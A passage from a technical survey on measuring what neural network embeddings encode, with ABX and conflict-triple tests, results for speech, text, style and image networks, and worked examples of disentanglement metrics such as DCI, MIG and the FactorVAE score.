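The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead fish in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain responses related to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so testing 12 layers requires *p* below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The formula for *p* can't give a value that low with fewer than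 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network also corrects for the number of layers, and can give a *p* below 0.05 with only 20 random networks.

Another solution is to choose the layer on one half of the data and report its score on the other half. The halves must contain different pictures or speakers, since splitting the triples at random would put some of the same ones in both. The choice can also come from earlier work, as in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), which uses HuBERT's ninth layer. However, the best layer may differ between versions of a network. *DC-Spin* (2024) reports the lowest ABX error at layer 10 in the smallest HuBERT and at the last layer in two larger ones.

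Scores near 100% leave little room for differences. Sharon and colleagues measured how much features such as pitch and pauses help to detect the end of a speaker's turn when added to a network's embeddings. The gain in AUC fell from 0.092 at the raw input to 0.006 at the last layer, where the embeddings alone already gave an AUC of 0.893. They therefore relied mainly on a measure of how accurate the predicted probabilities were, for which the gain fell proportionally less, from 0.053 to 0.018 bits. After they corrected for differences between speakers, the gain at the last layer was only 0.004 bits, so the features did add little there.

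In an ABX test, the experimenter can make the triples harder by using more similar values or an ACROSS attribute. Using every possible combination can make the test easier. *C-P Map* (2022) points out that in speaker recognition tests, pairing every recording with every other produces a large share of easy comparisons. Error rates also show differences more clearly than scores do. Scores of 99.0% and 99.5% look similar, but a network with the lower score makes twice as many errors.

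### What to report

- The number of stimuli and of values for each attribute, as well as the number of triples.
- The layer, the way of getting one vector per stimulus, and the distance, including whether the experimenter chose them before seeing the results.
- The ON, BY and ACROSS attributes, the treatment of ties and the order of averaging.
- The scores for the null set, the raw input and the untrained networks, with the number of untrained networks.
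- A confidence interval, and whether it comes from resampling pictures, speakers, fruits or something else.
- The number of layers, distances and networks tested, including those with disappointing results, and any correction for that number.
- The scores for individual values or pairs of values, since an average near 100% can hide one pair at 60%.
- The population to which the claim applies, such as new pictures of these ten fruits or fruit in general.

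## What these tests have found in speech, text and images

### Phonemes and speakers

A speech recogniser should respond to what someone says, whoever says it, so researchers often test phonemes and speakers together. HuBERT, one of the networks they test most, learns from recordings without transcripts. It trains by predicting which of a fixed set of sound clusters belongs in each hidden stretch of a recording. WavLM builds on HuBERT and adds training on noisy recordings.

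Poli and colleagues ran two ABX tests on every layer of the base versions of both networks, using English audiobook recordings. The phoneme test was ON the phoneme and BY the speaker and context. The speaker test was ON the speaker and BY the phoneme and context, so the same person says "bag" in A and X, and someone else says "bag" in B. In the first layer, speaker error was comparatively low and phoneme error was comparatively high.

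They also tested versions of both networks fine-tuned with Spin, a method that retrains only the last two layers to make their output independent of the speaker. Spin raised the speaker error in both networks, as it is designed to do, so the result mainly shows that the speaker test works.

Both tests measure separation, but not whether a change of phoneme outweighs a change of speaker. Measuring that would require conflict triples, such as one person's "bag" as X, another person's "bag" as A and the first person's "beg" as B. Part of the separation between speakers may come from differences in rooms and microphones, because volunteers recorded these audiobooks at home.

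*MAUBERT* (Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for phonemes in Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. HuBERT was trained on 960 hours of English speech. MauBERT is HuBERT after further training on labelled speech in 55 languages, which do not include these five.

| Phoneme error rate | Same speaker, same context | X from another speaker, same context | Same speaker, any context |
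|---|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features | 13.2% | 22.4% | 18.1% |
| HuBERT | 3.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| MauBERT, trained to predict phones | 3.0% | 3.8% | 5.5% |

HuBERT separates phonemes well even in languages it was not trained on. When X comes from another speaker, the error rises by about nine points for the acoustic features but only about one point for HuBERT.

Neighbouring sounds considerably affect HuBERT's embedding of a phoneme, and they affect MauBERT's much less. The test in the last column does not control for context, so B sometimes shares X's neighbouring sounds when A does not. HuBERT's error more than doubles in that column. MauBERT's error rises less, probably because a phone has the same label in every context in its training data.

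In English and French, all these networks made roughly twice as many errors on casual recorded conversations as on read speech. HuBERT's error within speakers, for example, was 9.4% on the conversations and 4.7% on read speech. The two sets contain different recordings, so speaking style may not account for the whole difference.

### Sound against meaning in spoken words

*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) tested six speech networks, including versions of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. It used pairs of words that sound similar, like "dog" and "dig", and pairs that mean nearly the same thing, like "dog" and "puppy".

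The synonyms came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Two words counted as near-homophones if the distance between their pronunciations was 0.4 or less. This distance is the number of phonemes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other, divided by the number of phonemes in the longer word. "Mind" and "mound" differ in one phoneme out of four, so their distance is 0.25. Only about one random pair of words in a thousand was within the 0.4 limit.

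Choi and colleagues cut each word out of its recording, ran it through the network alone, averaged the frames and compared words by cosine similarity. They subtracted the average similarity of random pairs, because it is close to 1 in some of these networks. Synonyms were closer than random pairs, but near-homophones were closer still, in every layer of every network. The results were nearly identical when all the words came from one speaker.

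This is evidence about prominence. It compares average similarities instead of counting wins in conflict triples, but synonym pairs and near-homophone pairs compete in the same way. The comparison somewhat favours sound, though. WordNet lists words under each of their senses, so "study" counts as a synonym of "read", "take" and "report", and a word cut out of its sentence lacks the context needed to identify the sense the speaker meant. Many synonym pairs are therefore looser matches than the near-homophone pairs, which are all close. HuBERT's large version gave the same order when Choi and colleagues ran whole sentences through it and cut out the words afterwards, at least wherever the confidence intervals did not overlap.

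Choi and colleagues also paired English words with words in six other languages, and found that synonyms were again closer than random pairs, even in a WavLM network trained only on English. They suggest that speech networks may have limited translation abilities, but cognates are a simpler explanation. English "music" and Italian "musica" mean the same thing and sound alike, so a network could place them together by sound.

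High scores on applied tasks had suggested that these networks capture more meaning than this, but a classifier can solve at least one of those tasks without a representation of meaning. In that task, a classifier uses a network's embeddings to identify what a spoken command requests, such as changing the language, and its accuracy can exceed 99%. Choi and colleagues gave a simple decision tree only the count of each word in the command, with no information about the words' meanings, and it scored 100% on the standard version of the test.

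In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to whole sentences. They used a speech synthesiser to read aloud 116,300 pairs of written sentences. Some pairs differ in grammar, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". Others differ in whether they make sense, such as "A kettle is used for boiling" and "A hammer is used for boiling".

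For each layer of 16 networks, He and colleagues trained a probe to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. For networks trained without transcripts, accuracy was above 90% on syntax, between 80% and 90% on word forms, and around 60% on concepts, where guessing gives 50%.

These results show that a probe can read the difference, but not that the difference is separated or prominent, because a probe can use a direction that barely affects the distances. The gap between grammar and concepts may also be smaller than it looks. In one example, the acceptable sentence has "really" where the unacceptable one has "ever". If the whole task follows this pattern, a probe can succeed by detecting "ever". Comparing trained networks with untrained ones does not rule this out, since training also makes words easier to recognise. All the recordings use the same clean synthetic voice, so the accuracies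 may not hold for ordinary speech.

### Language and meaning in XLM-R

Written translations allow a cleaner test of meaning, because a sentence and its translation often share few words. de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, tested XLM-R, a 12-layer network that learns to fill in hidden words in text from many languages. Their two tests use triples like these:

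| Test | X | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON language, ACROSS meaning | The cat is asleep | It is raining | Il pleut |
| ON meaning, ACROSS language | The cat is asleep | Le chat dort | Il pleut |

The sentences came from a collection of professional test material for translation systems in 36 languages, which form 630 language pairs. De Seyssel and colleagues drew about 100,000 triples for each pair and each test. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence and compared the averages using cosine similarity. Scores on the null sets were at or near 50%.

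Both scores were above chance at every stage of training, so the network separated both language and meaning on average. The score for language fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, while the score for meaning rose steadily. In the fully trained network, the score for language was highest in the lower layers. The score for meaning started lower, rose quickly from layer to layer and stayed high in the upper layers.

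This result is about separation and doesn't show that meaning outweighs language in the upper layers. Testing that would take a conflict triple with "Le chat dort" as A and "It is raining" as B. Names and numbers that both languages write the same way could let a representation pass the meaning test by matching written forms instead of meaning.

Across the 630 pairs, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.83 in the fully trained network. de Seyssel and colleagues conclude that meaning is less well preserved between languages that the network separates more strongly. The geometry of the test could produce much of this correlation by itself. Suppose a change of meaning always moves the embedding by 1, at right angles to the shift for language:

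| Shift between the languages | Margin in the language test | Margin in the meaning test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √2 − 1 = 0.41 | √2 − 1 = 0.41 |
| 3 | √10 − 1 = 2.16 | √10 − 3 = 0.16 |

A larger shift between the languages widens the margin for language and narrows the margin for meaning, as a strong effect of colour narrowed the margin for shape in the four drawings. With some noise, the ABX scores would move in the same directions. Testing meaning BY language, with paraphrases in a single language, would show whether the network really encodes less about meaning in some languages. The correlation is also less certain than one from 630 independent points, because the 630 pairs come from only 36 languages, each appearing in 35 pairs.

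de Seyssel and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict how well XLM-R's embeddings support three tasks. Languages that were easier to separate from the others had lower accuracy in labelling parts of speech. The score for meaning did not significantly predict accuracy in any task. That includes natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another and so seems to depend on meaning most directly.

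This suggests that the meaning score is a poor guide to performance, but the evidence on inference is limited. Only 13 of the 36 languages had inference data, and a regression on so few can easily miss a real relationship. Inference also requires reasoning that isn't needed to match translations, and de Seyssel and colleagues note that earlier research found flaws in the data used to build this inference test.

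### Writing style

Two sentences can say the same thing formally or informally. To test whether a measure of similarity registers such differences, Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, designed a task with four sentences. This is an invented example:

- Anchor 1: "r u coming tonight?"
- Anchor 2: "Are you coming this evening?"
- Sentence 1: "The film was excellent."
- Sentence 2: "that movie was sooo good"

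The task is to match each sentence with the anchor in the same style. The two anchors share their content, and so do the two sentences, so content gives no clue. The program computes a similarity, *sim*, for each combination and matches the sentences in the order given if:

(1 − sim(A1, S1))² + (1 − sim(A2, S2))² < (1 − sim(A1, S2))² + (1 − sim(A2, S1))²

In the example, the correct answer is the reverse order. STEL tests separation, much like an ABX test ON style and ACROSS content.

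The test uses a second anchor because style is a matter of degree. The data rank anchor 1 as less formal than anchor 2 and sentence 2 as less formal than sentence 1, but they don't measure how formal each one is. If both sentences are fairly formal, neither may be a good match for an informal anchor. On a sample of 602 items, the majority of five human judges gave the intended answer for 78% of items with both anchors and 62% with only one.

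Wegmann and Nguyen removed the formality and complexity items that the judges got wrong, which left 1,830 items covering formality, complexity, contractions such as "doesn't", and digits used as letters, as in "d00d". Of the 18 measures tested, a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters did best, with 77% correct. Counting three-letter sequences gave 55%, just above chance.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, turned the same material into conflict triples, under the name STEL-or-Content. The anchor might be "r u coming tonight?". The correct choice is "that movie was sooo good", which shares its style, and the wrong choice is "Are you coming this evening?", which shares its content. The table compares the general language network RoBERTa with the best of the versions that they fine-tuned for style:

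| Share correct | RoBERTa, STEL | RoBERTa, STEL-or-Content | Fine-tuned, STEL | Fine-tuned, STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 83% | 9% | 81% | 69% |
| Complexity | 73% | 1% | 59% | 24% |
| Digits as letters | 94% | 13% | 65% | 3% |
| Contractions | 100% | 0% | 99% | 4% |
| All items | 80% | 5% | 71% | 42% |

RoBERTa matches contractions perfectly when content gives no clue and never when content competes. So it separates sentences with contractions from those without, but content is far more prominent. (Wegmann and Nguyen had reported 61% for RoBERTa on STEL, so the two studies probably processed its embeddings differently.)

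The low scores are to be expected. In a contraction item, the wrong choice might differ from the anchor only in using "does not" instead of "doesn't", while the right choice is about a different subject. A network passes only if its embedding changes more when a contraction is expanded than when the subject changes. That would be a serious defect in a search engine, and a low score is a problem only for someone who wants to compare styles.

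Wegmann and colleagues obtained the better scores by training on Reddit comments. Each training example had one comment, a second by the same author and a third by someone else, and training moved the representations of the first two closer together and the third further away. The fine-tuned network got 24% of the STEL-or-Content items right when they chose the third comment at random, and 42% when they took it from the same conversation as the first. Within the same conversation, the topic no longer helped to identify the author, so the network had to rely more on style.

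A high score on STEL-or-Content is not enough to establish that an embedding represents style, because a network that pushed apart sentences with the same content would also score well. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside other tests. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the intended answer is sometimes wrong when there is only one anchor.

Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *STYLEDISTANCE*, replaced the comments with more closely matched training material. They had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active voice or the use of emojis. A network trained on a mixture of this material and the Reddit comments scored 29% on STEL-or-Content, compared with 22% for the earlier network.

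The earlier network scores 22% here and 42% above mostly because the two papers averaged the results differently. Patel and colleagues used a version of the test that has emojis as a fifth feature, and they gave all five features equal weight. Wegmann and colleagues weighted every item equally, so formality and complexity, which have the most items, largely determined the score. When the four original features are weighted by their number of items, StyleDistance scores about 45% and the earlier network about 43%. The new training material therefore helped mainly with contractions, digits and emojis.

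Patel and colleagues also tested whether the training carries over to features it did not include. A version trained only on the synthetic pairs scored 31% on average. The score fell to 22% without the pairs for the five tested features, and to 18% without related features as well, still well above RoBERTa's 5%. Results varied widely by feature. Removing the tested features lowered the score for formality only from 73% to 67%, but the score for contractions fell from 22% to 0%.

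### One benchmark, several kinds of style

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 models on 96 datasets in seven languages. The tasks include grouping texts by style, finding other texts by the same author, and matching a text to one in the same style when another choice shares its content instead. The last task generalises STEL-or-Content and is the only part of the benchmark that directly tests prominence.

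| Model | Matching style against content | Finding texts by the same author | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD, trained to recognise authors | 19.8 | 77.6 | 50.8 |
| STAR, trained to recognise authors | 23.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| StyleDistance | 44.0 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| E5-large-v2, a general text model | 15.8 | 49.9 | 41.8 |

LUAR-CRUD is best at finding authors, probably in part because each author tends to return to the same subjects. StyleDistance is much better at matching texts by style rather than content. When Rivera Soto and colleagues weighted the results by a definition of style that includes independence from content, StyleDistance came first overall. The choice between these models therefore depends on whether content is useful or distracting for the task.

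StyleDistance scored about 12 points higher on content independence than the 2022 network of Wegmann and colleagues, but its training data overlapped with two of the eleven datasets behind that score. Without those two datasets, its lead was about 2 points.

### Shape, colour and texture

Young children who learn a name for a new object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Feinman and Lake tested when small networks develop a similar preference. They compared the embedding of one object with those of three others, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. They took the object with the most similar embedding, by cosine similarity, as the network's choice. The test extends the conflict triple to three competing attributes, so it measures prominence.

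Feinman and Lake trained an image network to name objects by shape. Before training, it chose the shape match in 38% of trials, the colour match in 42% and the texture match in 20%. After training on eight categories with six examples of each, it chose the shape match in 75% of trials, even for shapes, colours and textures that had not appeared in training. Networks trained to name objects by colour came to favour the colour match, and needed fewer examples to do so.

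The results for untrained networks depended on how the experimenters drew the objects. When Feinman and Lake drew the texture onto the coloured shape, even an untrained network favoured shape, so they stored texture separately from colour.

A second experiment changed one attribute in small steps and recorded how quickly the similarity fell. In the simplest version, shape and colour were each a list of 20 zeros and ones, so flipping one digit was an equally large change in either. The sizes of shape and colour changes are usually hard to compare, and photographs have no such common unit. A network trained on shape names was far more sensitive to shape, but the published curve for this version comes from a single test object.

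These networks were tiny and trained on artificial objects. Liu and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINO suggests that training also affects prominence in larger image networks, but their pictures did not cross content with style. The fruit-SALAD pictures do, and tests using them also found differences between networks.

### Does context make a difference easier to see?

People can find two simple images hard to tell apart until the same element is added to both. Psychologists attribute this to Gestalt grouping, the tendency to perceive parts as a whole. For example, if two images each contain one dot, adding the same second dot to both may create a tilted line in one and an upright line in the other.

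Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 image networks for this effect. They measured the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of two images, added the same element to both, and measured it again. If the network added a fixed vector for the new element, the distance would stay the same. An increase means the element interacts with what was already in the images.

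The first experiment used 500 sets of dot images. In convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters, adding dots that created a difference in proximity, orientation or alignment increased the distance between representations only at the output layer. The second experiment used line drawings and other shapes from research on people. Most networks showed the effect for only a few of these shapes, and again only at the last stage. Networks trained without labels and those built on attention, a different way of combining parts of an image, generally resembled people less than the convolutional networks did.

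This experiment tests whether the effect of one difference depends on the rest of the image, as the interaction terms in a regression on distances do. It doesn't measure separation or prominence. Biscione and Bowers conclude that the networks' perception is fundamentally different from that of people, who are thought to group parts of an image before they recognize objects, which helps them recognize the objects. The absence of the effect in early layers supports this conclusion, but the comparison is indirect. The human data are reaction times for finding the odd one out among four images shown together, while the networks processed each image separately.

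### What recurs and what depends on the case

A network can separate an attribute well and still almost always place an item closer to one that shares a competing attribute instead. This happens with contractions in RoBERTa. Speech networks show a similar pattern with meaning, placing synonyms closer together than random pairs but not as close as near-homophones. Claims that a network "ignores" style or meaning often rest on comparisons between competing attributes. Such claims need a test in which the competing attribute is held fixed or gives no clue to the answer.

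Changing what training rewards changes the distances in all three domains. The clearest evidence comes from studies that changed little else. Feinman and Lake changed the names of the objects, Wegmann and colleagues changed how they chose the third comment, and Spin retrained the last two layers of existing networks. Comparisons between published networks are weaker evidence because those networks usually also differ in size and training data.

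The order in which attributes appear across the layers is less regular. XLM-R partly follows a progression from superficial attributes in early layers to meaning in late ones, but its separation of languages rises again in the last layer, perhaps because the network has to fill in a hidden word in the right language. In the speech networks that Choi and colleagues tested, similarity by sound and similarity by meaning were strongest in the same layers. Those layers were in the middle of the large version of wav2vec 2.0, while the large versions of HuBERT and WavLM kept their phonetic information to the end. A finding about the middle layers of one network therefore needs to be tested again before it is applied to another.

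Rankings of networks can also change with the stimuli. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues compared MauBERT with XEUS, a larger network trained on a million hours of speech in more than 4,000 languages. MauBERT had the lower average error on Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian (5.0% against 6.7%), while XEUS had the lower average error on English, French, German, Mandarin and Wolof (4.8% against 5.4%). MauBERT also has the lower average error over all ten languages, but choosing a network for a single language, such as Wolof, requires the scores for that language.

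## What disentanglement metrics measure that distances do not

A representation is *disentangled* if each attribute has its own coordinate or group of coordinates. The embeddings of the four drawings are disentangled, because colour affects only the first coordinate and shape affects only the second. Several metrics measure this property, and some use stimuli much like those of an ABX test.

A representation can get perfect ABX scores without being disentangled. With colour held fixed, a network can separate circles from squares even if changing the shape moves the representations of red drawings in one direction and those of blue drawings in the opposite direction. Even if the direction is always the same, shape may not have a coordinate of its own.

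### Rotating the four drawings

Suppose we rotate the four embeddings by 45 degrees around the origin:

| Drawing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Blue square | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |

All the distances stay the same, so every BY, ACROSS and conflict score does too. However, each coordinate now changes with both attributes. Going from red to blue adds 2.12 to both coordinates, and going from circle to square subtracts 0.71 from the first and adds 0.71 to the second.

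Cosine and Mahalanobis distances don't change under rotation either. Standardised distance does, because it rescales each coordinate separately. Before the rotation, it is 2 for a change of either colour or shape. Afterwards, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.12, and the distance is 2.68 for colour and 0.89 for shape.

The rotation does not change the results of a search engine that ranks pictures by straight-line distance, but it matters to someone who wants to recolour a picture by editing one number or explain what a single unit responds to. Some training objectives are also unaffected by it. CLIP's objective depends on the angles between image and text embeddings, which stay the same when both are rotated together, so there is little reason to expect colour to have its own coordinate in CLIP's output.

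For years, researchers tried to train networks to find such coordinates without labels, often by encouraging the coordinates to be statistically independent. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that this cannot work in general. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning them without labels requires suitable assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if two independent attributes follow bell curves with the same spread, their rotated mixtures are also independent and follow the same curves, so nobody can tell from the data which pair is the original. The metrics below avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the attributes of every stimulus.

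### When the direction depends on the context

If the blue square in the original drawings moves from (3, 1) to (3, −1), changing a circle to a square adds 1 to the second coordinate for red drawings and subtracts 1 for blue ones.

With colour held fixed, the ABX score for shape is still 100%, since a red circle is at distance 0 from another red circle and 1 from a red square, and likewise for blue. ACROSS colour, it is 50%:

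| X | A | B | d(A, X) | d(B, X) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Blue circle | Blue square | 3 | 3.16 | Success |
| Blue circle | Red circle | Red square | 3 | 3.16 | Success |
| Red square | Blue square | Blue circle | 3.61 | 3.16 | Failure |
| Blue square | Red square | Red circle | 3.61 | 3.16 | Failure |

The 50% is not random guessing, since the test always succeeds when X is a circle and always fails when it is a square.

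*Direction consistency* measures the reversal directly. For each context, the difference vector is the embedding with one value of the attribute minus the embedding with the other value. Direction consistency is the average cosine between these vectors over all pairs of contexts. A value of 1 means the direction is always the same. For shape, the difference vectors are (0, 1) for red drawings and (0, −1) for blue ones, so the consistency is −1. For colour, they are (3, 0) for circles and (3, −2) for squares, so the consistency is 0.83.

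In a crossed set, the straight-line distances are enough to calculate this. Write RC for the red circle, BS for the blue square and so on. The cosine for shape is:

[d(RC, BS)² + d(RS, BC)² − d(RC, BC)² − d(RS, BS)²] / [2 × d(RC, RS) × d(BC, BS)]

The original drawings give (10 + 10 − 9 − 9) / 2 = 1, and the altered ones give (10 + 10 − 9 − 13) / 2 = −1. Direction consistency therefore provides information that the ABX scores do not, but the table of distances already contains that information. No calculation on that table can show whether an attribute has its own coordinate, because rotating the representation does not change the table.

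Noise lowers direction consistency considerably when embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose a change of shape always moves a 512-number embedding by 1 in the same direction, and each number also varies between instances with a standard deviation of 0.1. Difference vectors between single drawings would have an average cosine of about 0.09. If the experimenter first averages the embeddings of 100 instances of each drawing, the cosine rises to about 0.91. A low cosine from single stimuli is therefore weak evidence that the direction varies.

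### Directions in image networks and in the brain

*StyleComposer* reports direction consistency in CLIP for five scenes, including a lighthouse and a cat by a window. The researchers changed colour by rotating each picture's hues in 23 steps of 15 degrees, and texture by regenerating each scene in 12 styles, such as mosaic and embroidery. For each scene, they averaged the directions of all edits of the same kind, then compared these averages between scenes.

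| Edit | Mean cosine between scenes | Range over the ten pairs of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

Leaving out any one scene kept the mean at or below 0.31 for hue and 0.44 for texture.

The hue figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the direction depends on the scene, because hues form a circle and the 23 steps go almost all the way round it. If CLIP represented hue as the same circle for every scene, each scene's average direction would point from its original hue towards the centre, and scenes that started with opposite hues would have opposite directions. Five starting hues spread evenly around the circle would then give a mean cosine of −0.25, even though the representation of hue did not vary between scenes. The five scenes started with different palettes, such as teal and orange or red and violet. Comparing the same change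 in every scene, such as red to blue, would avoid this problem.

The texture edits all started from the same photographic style, so the 0.37 is easier to interpret. However, regenerating a scene can also move or reshape its objects, which would lower the cosine.

*StyleComposer* also tests whether colour has its own group of directions in the image generator Flux, which works on a compressed code with 16 numbers for each position in the picture. Across 512 plain-coloured images, three directions account for 97% of the variation in the code. When the colours of the five scenes were edited, 93% of the change in the code lay along these three directions, compared with 19% for a change spread evenly over all 16 dimensions.

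Disentanglement also requires other attributes to stay out of colour's three directions. Even with matched palettes, texture edits put 56% of their change in those directions and layout edits put 39%. These are shares of each edit's own change, so a texture edit may still move the code less along those directions than a colour edit does.

Neuroscientists use a measure much like direction consistency, called the *parallelism score*. It comes from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, presented in 2019 and published in full in 2020), a study of recordings from monkeys. The score is the average cosine between the vectors that lead from one value of a variable to the other under different conditions. When the conditions can be paired in several ways, the score uses the pairing with the highest average. Searching for that pairing can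 raise the score by chance, so the result needs to be compared with scores from shuffled data. A crossed set needs no search because its design already determines the pairs.

A high parallelism score means a distinction learned in one context carries over to others. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* gives the example of a linear classifier that identifies which of two observations results from applying an action to the other. If the score is very high, the classifier also works on pairs outside its training set.

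Reversed directions occur in real recordings too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained to tell left from right using neural activity related to a person's own position on a screen. Chance was 0.5, and the classifier scored 0.73 on activity related to the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on activity related to the prey they had not chosen. A score that far below chance means the same axis distinguishes left from right, but with the two sides swapped.

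### Scores from stimuli that share one attribute

Two widely used disentanglement metrics keep one attribute fixed and vary the others, the reverse of a minimal pair. If the fixed attribute has its own coordinate, that coordinate should not change.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced the earlier metric in *β-VAE*, a paper named after their network. A β-VAE compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image, and β sets the strength of a penalty that encourages the numbers to be independent. The score is calculated as follows:

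1. Choose an attribute at random, such as colour.
2. Generate many pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same colour, and all their other attributes are random.
3. For each pair, take the absolute difference in each coordinate, then average these differences over the pairs.
4. Repeat this many times, and train a linear classifier to identify the shared attribute from the averaged differences.
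5. Report the classifier's accuracy.

In the original four drawings, pairs that share a colour have average differences of (0, 0.5), because their shapes differ half the time. Pairs that share a shape have average differences of (1.5, 0). The classifier can tell these averages apart, so the score is 100%.

After the 45-degree rotation, the averages are (0.35, 0.35) and (1.06, 1.06). Neither coordinate stays constant, but the classifier can still identify the shared attribute from the size of the averages, so the score remains about 100%. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, object that the linear classifier allows an attribute to correspond to a combination of coordinates instead of a single one.

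The main objection in "Disentangling by Factorising" is that the score can be perfect even when the network has lost an attribute entirely. The paper shows a β-VAE that encodes a shape's horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignores its orientation, and still scores 100% on these four attributes. When a pair shares its size or one of its positions, one coordinate stays the same. When it shares only its orientation, all three coordinates change, and the classifier learns to answer "orientation".

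Kim and Mnih proposed a replacement, usually called the *FactorVAE score* after the network in the same paper. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calculates it this way:

1. Measure the variance of each coordinate over 10,000 random images, and exclude coordinates with a variance below 0.05.
2. Choose an attribute and generate 64 images that all have the same value of it, such as 64 red drawings. All other attributes are random.
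3. Divide each coordinate's variance in this batch by its variance in step 1, and note which coordinate has the lowest result.
4. Repeat this for many batches. For each coordinate, record which attribute was fixed most often when that coordinate had the lowest result.
5. Use this record to guess the fixed attribute in new batches, and report the accuracy.

The score is 100% for the original drawings, because the first coordinate has zero variance when colour is fixed and the second has zero variance when shape is fixed. After the 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates have equal variance in every batch, and the score drops to 50%. It also drops to 50% if the network encodes only colour, because the one remaining coordinate always has the lowest variance.

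However, the FactorVAE score depends only on which coordinate varies least, not on how little it varies. For the four drawings, the score stays at 100% for any rotation of less than 45 degrees, so a score of 100% doesn't rule out substantial mixing.

*Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) returns to the logic of minimal pairs by varying one attribute, keeping the others fixed and finding the coordinate that varies most. It reports that this version of the score agreed better with visual judgements of disentanglement than the FactorVAE score did.

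### DCI, MIG and MCC

Other common metrics don't need batches of matched images. They need a collection of stimuli with known attributes.

Eastwood and Williams proposed **DCI** (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in 2018. The experimenter trains a model to predict each attribute from the embedding, then measures how important each coordinate is for each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate is important for only one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

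For disentanglement, let P be the share of a coordinate's total importance that goes to a given attribute, and let K be the number of attributes. Then:

disentanglement of a coordinate = 1 + Σ P log_K P

The sum runs over the attributes, and the overall score is an average of the coordinates' scores, weighted by each coordinate's total importance. With two attributes, a coordinate scores 1 if it is important only for colour, and 0 if it is equally important for colour and shape. A split of 90% to 10% lowers the score to 0.53.

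The **mutual information gap** (MIG) measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about an attribute than the second most informative one does. It divides this difference by the attribute's entropy and averages the result over attributes. The implementation described in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) estimates the information by sorting each coordinate's values into 20 equal bins.

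The **mean correlation coefficient** (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between attributes and coordinates when each attribute is paired with a different coordinate to make that average as high as possible.

These are the results for the four drawings, using linear predictors on standardised coordinates for DCI and 20 bins for MIG:

| Metric | No rotation | 10 degrees | 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
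| β-VAE score | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FactorVAE score | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The metrics differ most on the slight rotation. MIG falls to 0 because both coordinates now take four distinct values, so either one alone identifies the drawing. In real embeddings, variation between instances would hide some of these small shifts, and MIG would fall more gradually.

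The metrics also give conflicting scores for trained networks. Rasal and colleagues trained the same image network design ten times on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Its average scores were 0.92 for FactorVAE, 0.83 for DCI disentanglement and 0.22 for MIG. A reader who saw only the FactorVAE score would think the network almost perfectly disentangled, but would conclude the opposite from MIG alone.

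A low MIG is also ambiguous, because the coordinates may mix the attributes or contain no information about them. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) proves for a simplified linear model that training with β above 1 drives both the information in the embedding and the MIG to zero. An ABX test with the other attributes held fixed can distinguish the two cases. It gives 100% for the rotated drawings and 50% for an embedding that contains no information.

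### Counting dimensions for shape and texture

Another approach uses matched images to estimate how many coordinates a network devotes to an attribute. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) developed it in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) applied it to image classifiers in *Shape or Texture*.

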